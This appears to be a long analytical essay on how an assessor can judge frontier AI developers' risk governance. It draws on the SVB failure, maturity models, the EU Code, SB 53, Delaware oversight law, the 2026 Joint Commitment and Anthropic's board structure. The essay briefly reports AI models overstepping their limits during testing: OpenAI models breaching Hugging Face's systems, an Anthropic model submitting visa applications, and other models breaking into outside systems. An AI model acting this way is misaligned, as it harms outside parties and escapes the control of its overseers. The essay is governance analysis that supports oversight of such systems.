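Fixed thresholds go out of date in both banking and AI, but in opposite directions. Inflation makes banks larger in dollars, so a fixed dollar threshold gradually covers banks that regulators did not originally have in mind. A fixed threshold for training compute covers fewer of the models that matter over time.

Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Federal Reserve plans to raise the size thresholds above which banks face tougher standards. It may also update the thresholds every five years to reflect inflation and economic growth, according to 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛*. It was still considering the five-year updates on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

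### Silicon Valley Bank: known problems that nobody fixed in time

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had grown quickly by serving technology companies and their investors. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Federal insurance normally covers up to $250,000, so customers with more than that in an account have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. When SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities and tried to raise capital, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on March 10, 2023.

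Total assets would not have revealed this danger. A bank with $100 billion of mostly insured deposits is much less likely to suffer a run than one with $100 billion of mostly uninsured deposits, but a rule based only on assets treats them the same. User counts have a similar weakness as a measure of an AI company's impact.

The Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. The review, led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed poor management, weakened regulations and lax oversight by the Federal Reserve's own staff (Fortune, 2023). It called the bank's leadership "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

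When SVB collapsed, it had 31 unresolved problems that examiners had identified, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". He also wrote that the spread of trouble from SVB had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework". That framework matches standards to a bank's size and risk.

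Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as an internal effort with a short timetable and limited scope. In September 2026 Bowman announced Starling's initial findings. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. It also found that examiners believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

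Bowman also said that the looser rules of the tailoring framework had not delayed supervisors. This is disputed. In a February letter to her, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote that several earlier government reviews had found deregulation to be a key contributor to the failures of 2023, and that she had voted for it. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the initial findings as an assessment of what three earlier reviews had concluded. Bowman's defense of the looser rules therefore deserves less weight than both reviews' finding that supervisors were too slow to act. Looser rules and slow supervision could both have contributed, since a regulator can weaken some of its rules and be slow to enforce the rest.

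Someone assessing an AI company should ask how long known safety problems have stayed open, as well as how many there are. A long list of findings might mean that the safety team is good at its job, but if the oldest are a year old, the company has a problem that more testing won't solve. The Federal Reserve's response to the Starling findings may also be worth copying. Its examination teams must now send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. An AI developer's testers could send a similar report to the board.

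### Whether stronger risk governance improves outcomes

Better governance should lead to fewer disasters, but this is hard to demonstrate. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a maturity model for companies that use AI agents, with five levels and 12 areas of governance. In simulations, organizations with higher maturity had fewer incidents and less uncontrolled spread of agents. This is weak evidence because the people who build simulations decide how governance affects the agents, so the results can show that a theory makes sense but not that it describes real companies.

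Data on real companies have a different problem. Careful executives may be more likely both to set up a strong risk committee and to avoid dangerous bets, so the companies with committees could do better even if the committees achieve nothing. As an invented example, suppose that there are 500 cautious banks, of which 2 percent fail, and 500 bold ones, of which 10 percent fail. Suppose too that 400 of the cautious banks have a strong risk committee but only 100 of the bold ones do, and that the committees have no effect:

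| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong committee | 400 (8 fail) | 100 (10 fail) | 18 of 500 | 3.6% |
| No strong committee | 100 (2 fail) | 400 (40 fail) | 42 of 500 | 8.4% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would find that banks with strong committees failed less than half as often. Comparing cautious banks only with each other could reduce the error, but caution is hard to measure.

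The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Some companies strengthen their governance because they have just had a disaster or because a regulator thinks they are dangerous. If a study includes many such companies, strong governance could appear useless or even harmful when it was helping. A finding of no effect therefore needs as much scrutiny as a finding of a large effect.

Size-based rules make a better study possible because researchers could compare companies just above and just below a threshold. A bank holding company with $51 billion in assets must eventually have a risk committee, while one with $49 billion does not have to, although the two are otherwise likely to be similar. Researchers could also follow the banks with $500 million to $1 billion in assets that no longer have to meet the FDIC's audit requirements, and see whether their losses rise compared with those of slightly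 larger banks.

Both comparisons would have flaws. Some banks may deliberately stay below a threshold, and some will keep their committees and audits even when they aren't required to. Failures are also rare, so researchers might have to study smaller losses instead. Still, comparing companies that a rule forces to change with similar companies that it doesn't removes much of the effect of executives' own choices.

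Statistical studies of this kind are not realistic for frontier AI, because there are too few developers and their models change too quickly. The case for stronger governance at these developers will have to rest mainly on reasoning, evidence from other industries and careful study of individual incidents.

### The objection that maturity scales reward paperwork

A company could have a clear procedure, follow it every time and still make bad decisions. For example, its written rule might allow the release of any model that fails in more than half of its attempts to break into a network. The company could train everyone to use this rule, apply it consistently and reach level 3, even though an attacker with such a model could try several times.

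*The CASE Framework* makes the related criticism that maturity models for AI agents measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organization has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities for the ways those agents can fail.

Designers of maturity scales are aware of the danger. Paulk and colleagues complained that organizations too often mistook their questionnaire for the model itself. Dotan and colleagues admit that a company could score well on their scale and still do a lot of harm, because the scale does not measure whether the company's efforts to reduce risk succeed. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They hope that companies will feel less pressure to game a voluntary scale. If they are right, making a score a condition of release, as *The Moral Check* proposes, would increase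 that pressure.

Companies also appear to find it easier to make commitments than to put them into practice. In a 2022 survey of public disclosures that Dotan and colleagues cite, 76 percent of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, ethics staff or similar activities. Only 9 percent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 percent keeping a log of incidents. Dotan and colleagues suggest looking for the same pattern within a company's scores, because high marks for governing and low marks for everything else may mean that it largely ignores its own policies.

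The best reply to the objection is that good judgment cannot reliably replace process. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 organizations often build products that work, thanks to the "heroics" of talented people. But when a forceful manager who resisted shortcuts leaves, the organization loses that protection. This is a concern at a company such as OpenAI, which has lost several experienced safety staff. A written procedure can preserve some of what those people knew, and it gives an auditor something to compare with what actually happened.

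Too much process can make judgment worse. 杨 reports that Bowman criticized the Federal Reserve's own supervisory committees for delaying decisions and giving examiners an excuse not to act. An AI developer that sends every dangerous result through four committees may keep thorough records but have no one who feels responsible for stopping a launch.

An assessor can test judgment more directly with drills. The company could take 40 old test results, including 20 that turned out to be dangerous, remove identifying details and give them to its current reviewers. If the reviewers recommend a delay for 17 of the dangerous ones, they caught 85 percent, but if they also recommend a delay for 15 of the 20 harmless ones, they are probably just being cautious about everything. Drills would also help with the shortage of real cases at level 4, although reviewers may be more careful if they know it is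 a drill, and old cases may not resemble the next danger.

### How AI differs from software projects and banks

AI changes faster than either standard allows for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites data from 2024 in which major models appeared about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release six or seven models in the two years that a software organization typically needs to climb one maturity level, or that a bank has to appoint a chief risk officer. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, they would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

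Gomez and colleagues argue that audits of a model's behavior lose their value quickly, because people find new ways around its safeguards. They argue that audits of security and monitoring systems stay useful for longer, and that audits of who has the authority to decide stay useful longest. Maturity levels are therefore more useful for judging how a company makes release decisions than for judging whether its latest model is safe, which requires new tests for each model.

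New technology also makes past performance a weaker guide. Paulk and colleagues warned that even a mature organization gets less predictable results when it builds something unprecedented, though they expected it to find its problems earlier than an immature one would. Frontier developers build something unprecedented several times a year, so an assessor should rely less on their good record with earlier models than on a good record at an ordinary software company.

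Another difference is that AI companies can harm outsiders as well as customers. The Capability Maturity Model is for organizations that serve a customer, who can complain about a late or faulty product and hire someone else next time. OpenAI's models, however, breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A development process optimized for customer satisfaction could work very well by its own measures and do nothing to protect outsiders. Banks can also harm outsiders, but their regulators have had much longer to develop rules for it.

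Finally, AI has no settled measure of risk. Assets are an imperfect measure of a bank's importance, as SVB showed, but they are at least counted in dollars, a unit everyone accepts. The danger of a model has no comparable unit, and Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and methods for evaluating AI as still undeveloped. A developer and a regulator could agree that stricter governance should begin at a certain level of danger and still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

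An assessor can get around some of these problems by combining the two approaches, with the impact rating setting the minimum level of maturity. For the handling of dangerous test results, a reasonable starting point is:

- **Low impact:** level 2, because the company could repair the worst credible result of a mistake.
- **Medium impact:** level 3, because the public's safety should not depend on which team happened to find the danger.
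- **High impact:** level 4, because the company can't afford to learn its error rate from real disasters.

Companies with high impact should also meet some fixed requirements whatever their maturity level, as large banks do. For example, they should have a senior risk officer who reports directly to the board. They should not get the two years that banks are given to comply. A developer that expects its next model to raise its impact from medium to high should meet the higher standard before it starts testing that model, since the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.

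## What law and public pledges require of AI companies' governance

A company can't object that duties imposed by law or accepted publicly are too demanding, as it could with a maturity level chosen by an assessor. For a developer of frontier models, these duties come mainly from the European Union's AI Act, the laws of a few US states, Delaware company law, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026.

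| Duty | Who has it | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for severe risks, from the board down | Companies that signed the EU's code of practice | The European Commission | If the company has also broken the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers, under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
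| Much the same, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, under New York's RAISE Act | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Have a system that brings critical risks to the board, and use it | Directors of Delaware companies | Shareholders, by suing | Damages, which go to the company |
| Run four layers of controls and audits | The six signatories of the Joint Commitment | Nobody with the power to enforce it | No set penalty |

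The maximum fines differ greatly. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million equals less than 11 minutes of revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity, or about a lawsuit that cites the violation, than about California's fine.

### The European Union: who is responsible for what

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the severe risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify how they should divide the work. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't sign it have to show this another way.

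Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter divides the work into four responsibilities. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for managing them. At least one other executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor those executives. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements work, with outside help where appropriate. A company that assigns the responsibilities this way meets this part of the commitment, but it can also choose another structure that suits it. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

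This is close to the three lines model, but it adds a useful rule that the executive who owns a risk can't also monitor how well the company manages it. In the imagined launch, the head of product could own the risk that the new model breaks into company networks, but another executive would have to do the monitoring. Commitment 8 doesn't give that second executive a veto, so the company could still launch on time without breaking the commitment if the chief executive sided with the head of product.

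The commitment also requires that the people responsible for managing risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An assessor would look for evidence such as Leike's complaint that OpenAI's Superalignment team was "struggling for compute". The complaint would not prove a breach by itself, because a company can argue about how much computing power is appropriate.

The last part of Commitment 8 covers risk culture, which Robinson thought was OpenAI's real problem. Leaders should set an example, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the company's incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking. Culture is hard to inspect, but the Code suggests some signs of a healthy one, including anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. An assessor can request the results of the last two surveys and ask what the company changed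 between them. If the company has never run such a survey, that is also evidence about its culture.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but an assessor can't accuse it of breaking the Code's commitments, because it never made them.

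The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the rules on August 2, 2026, so it has had only four months to show how strictly it will interpret words such as "appropriate". Because it can demand documents and test models itself, it can check Commitment 8 much more thoroughly than an outside assessor can. For now, the assessor's best approach is to ask the company who holds each of the four responsibilities. If the company takes two weeks to name those people, the responsibilities probably meant little in practice before the assessor asked.

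### US states: making companies follow their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks and how it reviews the results before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure this testing and review happen.

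The law doesn't specify what those practices should be. One company could describe a board committee with a veto and another a weekly meeting of product managers, and both would comply. But each company must then do what it described. If a company promises in its framework that an executive from outside the product team will review every dangerous test result, and then launches a model without that review, it has broken state law as well as its own policy.

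This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company could easily break a promise that "an executive outside the product team will review the result within two days," so its lawyers may prefer "we will review results as appropriate," which is almost impossible to break. Companies can also weaken a framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. An assessor should therefore keep old versions and compare them with new ones, because a deleted deadline may reveal more than a new page about the company's values.

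SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before a model has customers, but the public may never see them.

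SB 53 covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that responded badly to people planning suicide would harm them one at a time, so a company's framework could ignore this danger and still comply with SB 53, even if many more than 50 people died in a year. An assessor should therefore not treat compliance with the law as a sign that a company has all its serious risks under control. Other state laws deal with chatbots, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

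New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its governance rules closely follow California's, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The state is also setting up an office for AI developers in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff should therefore be able to tell whether a company's risk committee makes decisions.

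These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), it would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and prevent states from adding their own rules. One national rule would be simpler for developers and would protect people in states that have no such law. However, states could no longer respond to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked, as it was when the companies signed the Joint Commitment.

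### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware courts have held since the 1990s that directors must make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems at their company. Directors can fail in this duty by never setting up a system for reporting such problems to them, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its reports.

For years, shareholders who sued over this duty almost always lost. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one such suit to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the directors. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes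 gave no sign that the directors heard about them.

Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that inspectors regularly visited its plants. The court held that this was not enough. Even if managers were dealing with food safety, the directors needed their own system for monitoring it, because food safety was critical to a company that sold only ice cream. The court allowed the case to go ahead on the assumption that the shareholder's allegations were true, without deciding whether the directors were liable.

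Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that employees' safety complaints had no reliable route to the directors, and that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances instead of investigating whether the plane was safe. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to go ahead. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to set up an ombudsperson program for staff.

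The $237.5 million went to Boeing, not to the families of the people who died. Shareholders who bring this kind of case sue on the company's behalf, for damage the directors did to it. Harm to outsiders therefore counts only if it also harms the company, as the crashes did by costing Boeing billions of dollars. If an AI model did great damage to outsiders but cost its developer little, shareholders would have little to claim. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but those people can't sue to enforce this.

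A shareholder also has to prove a lot:

- The directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness is not enough.
- The board can't fairly decide for itself whether the company should sue, usually because too many of its members would be suing themselves.
- Specific facts support the claim. Shareholders usually have to find these in board minutes and similar records before the court lets them question anyone.

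The case of SolarWinds, a software company, shows how hard it is to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Hackers inserted malicious code into one of its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to SolarWinds, but found that the complaint described poor oversight rather than bad faith. He also gave weight to the shareholders' failure to show that the company had broken any law.

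The same weakness could defeat a case against an AI developer's directors. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, but AI developers have had few such rules to follow. SB 53 changes this somewhat. If directors learn that the company is ignoring its published framework and do nothing, a shareholder can now argue that they knowingly let it break the law.

In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers have a similar duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring during tests. A court would want to know whether anyone passed that warning on to the directors and, if so, what the directors did.

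Some developers are not Delaware companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so its shareholders would have to rely on Texas law. But an assessor can ask any company the questions these cases raise: which committee is responsible for dangerous models, when it last met, which reports managers must send it, and whether the minutes show that anyone discussed them. If a company has poor answers, its board is badly placed to prevent a disaster, even if the company never loses in court.

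### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment followed a summer in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although both signed the EU's Code. Meta signed the Joint Commitment but not the Code, so the Commitment is the clearest public promise an assessor can use for Meta.

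Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
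3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the operating teams and all the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

A company that did all this would have a better structure than many developers have had. Its directors would hear directly from the people who run and check the controls, which shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing said was missing at those companies. However, the text gives nobody the power to stop a release. The board committee has to make sure that the company fixes problems, but the company could still launch a model before fixing it.

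The auditors' task is also narrow, because they assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 60 percent of requests for help with hacking. If it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended, although the other 40 percent get through. A careful company would also ask its auditor whether 60 percent is good enough, but none of the four layers requires it to.

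President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Even so, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. If a developer advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could bring a similar case.

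The FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence lead the government's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October the task force told companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced this instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The instruction goes beyond the Joint Commitment, whose four layers report to the company's own board rather than to the government.

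The September agreement contained no dates. On December 3, the companies and the task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column suggests what an assessor could ask for.

| Deadline | Commitment | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its leader, and whom that person reports to |
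| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the scope of the work, and any other business it does with the company |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published document with a date for each control |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping its promises | The committee's members, the date it met, and what it decided |

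The roadmaps also have to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). That report describes the board committee's meeting as a firm obligation. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company could miss that date without breaking its promise.

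As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, receive its first report two years later and still have met every deadline. Oddly, the auditor also has to be in place a month before the company needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This could help if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but it would then be auditing rules it helped write.

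The deadlines are short by the standards of corporate governance. The companies gave themselves about three months from signing to hire an auditor, and four to hold a board committee meeting. A large US bank has more than two years to set up its risk committee. But if AI models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's researchers found, they will have slightly more than doubled between the signing and the end of January.

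### Is self-regulation enough?

The Joint Commitment relies on external auditors. If outsiders can understand a model well enough to audit it, complexity is not a good reason to keep the government out. Some argue for self-regulation on the grounds that developers understand their models better than anyone else does. Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for someone from outside to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This concern has some merit, since a regulator without skilled staff might demand useless tests and miss the important ones.

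Speed is a better argument for voluntary standards, which companies can update faster than legislators can change the law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had made an earlier House task force's ideas for legislation obsolete. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, more than a year before it takes effect. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so they could respond to a new danger within weeks.

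Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a commercial reason to expect companies to behave well: "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies still have to earn that trust, since 73 percent of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they won't notice if a chatbot's developer skipped a test for hacking ability. Published audit results would help, but the four layers don't require companies to publish any.

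Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the agreement as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Earlier pledges have a mixed record. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Several did, and California later made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so the voluntary pledge helped create a practice that legislators could build on. But the evaluation that gave 12 companies a median score of 20 percent for risk governance came out after that deadline. The pledge seems to have done more to get companies to publish documents than to improve their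 governance.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects self-regulation as a solution. Duball quotes him as saying that "the only way" to reduce the harms of AI is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race among developers. He argues that the race leads developers to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. If he is right, even well-meaning executives will find it hard to delay a launch while their competitors go ahead. A voluntary agreement among six companies could ease this pressure if each company trusted the others to keep it, but without published audits they can't easily tell whether the others are complying.

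Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, but how much more depends on what victims have to prove. Under an ordinary negligence rule, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, argues that victims can't prove this when the evidence is held inside the developer's laboratory. It proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, as with explosives and toxic chemicals.

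Whether a developer is strictly liable or liable only for negligence can determine whether buying a safeguard saves it money. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard prevents an average of $25 million in harm (0.005 × $5 billion), so it is well worth having. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for any disaster, so it would save money by buying the safeguard. If victims had to prove negligence and succeeded only one time in five, the safeguard would save the developer an average of only $5 million, less than its price. This leaves out the possibility that skipping the safeguard makes negligence easier to prove, which would give the developer more reason to buy it.

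Strict liability also has drawbacks. Developers would have to pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, so they might withhold useful products. Liability is also less effective when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. A developer with $100 billion would lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one. This is the best argument for adding rules that apply before release. Governments regulate nuclear power this way, with licenses and inspections as well as liability for accidents.

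Existing law may already reach some of these harms. OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a state law against computer crime, and they argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the model acted autonomously. Unlike people suing OpenAI's directors in Delaware, they don't need to own shares in the company. If they win, developers will have a direct financial reason to control their models during tests. Anthropic already warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its draft share prospectus, according to Duball.

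*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. A company that can show it ran the right tests and acted on the results is in a better position than one that can only say so. But the same records could help victims prove negligence, so some lawyers will advise their clients to write less down unless the law requires the records.

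The people behind the Joint Commitment disagree about what should come next. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while the chief executives of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. The text allows for its measures to become law. Until they do, an assessor should record voluntary promises separately from legal duties, and should give a company little credit for hiring an auditor until the auditor has reported and the company has acted on the findings.

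## Checking whether the board can stop management

The Joint Commitment requires companies to send reports to a board committee, but it doesn't require that the committee be able to stop a launch. An assessor therefore has to work out from each company's own arrangements whether its directors could do so. In the imagined launch, the safety team wants a six-week delay and the executives want to keep the original date. Five questions help to predict what would happen next:

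1. **Who appoints and removes the directors?** A director who owes a seat to the chief executive will find it harder to overrule the chief executive.
2. **What information reaches them?** The directors need the safety team's recommendation before the launch, preferably from the safety team itself.
3. **What can they halt?** Some boards can stop a single release. Others may have no practical option except to dismiss the chief executive.
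4. **What do they stand to gain?** A delay can cost a director with a large shareholding a lot of money.
5. **Have they ever used the power?** A board that has never refused management anything may agree with its executives, or it may be unable to stand up to them.

Companies publish a good deal about who chooses their directors but very little about what the directors read or refuse to approve. An assessor who relies on public documents will therefore answer the first question much better than the second or the fifth.

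### Anthropic: a trust that chooses most of the directors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two groups share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent, so even together they can't outvote the founders.

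The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but this majority is less secure than it looks because the Trust can fill only three of them entirely as it likes. The fourth is a designated seat. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the Trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

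Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to leave this work to independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The exemption allows an executive to help contest the Trust's choices.

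Empty seats can matter more than any of these rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, one of the four board seats that the Trust fills had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over delaying a launch, he could have cast the deciding vote. An assessor should count the filled seats and check whether the charter that took effect at the listing still has this tie-break.

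The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must give the nominating committee advance notice of new appointments. Four of the five positions were filled in October. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, one of the fields in which Anthropic says the Trust should have expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

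Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Less is public about what the directors and trustees learn. Since at least 2023, the Trust has had a right to advance notice of some important actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). One example, from loops, is transferring a sufficiently capable model, but neither account makes clear whether releasing a model counts. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis,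 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust chose both, which is a point in the committee's favor. An assessor should ask what the two receive before each launch, and whether the safety team can write to them without going through an executive.

#### Who decides whether to release a model

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The registration statement's opening pages don't contain one. In them, Anthropic describes the Trust's power to elect and remove directors, and states that the Trust's share carries no votes on matters put to shareholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic also states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

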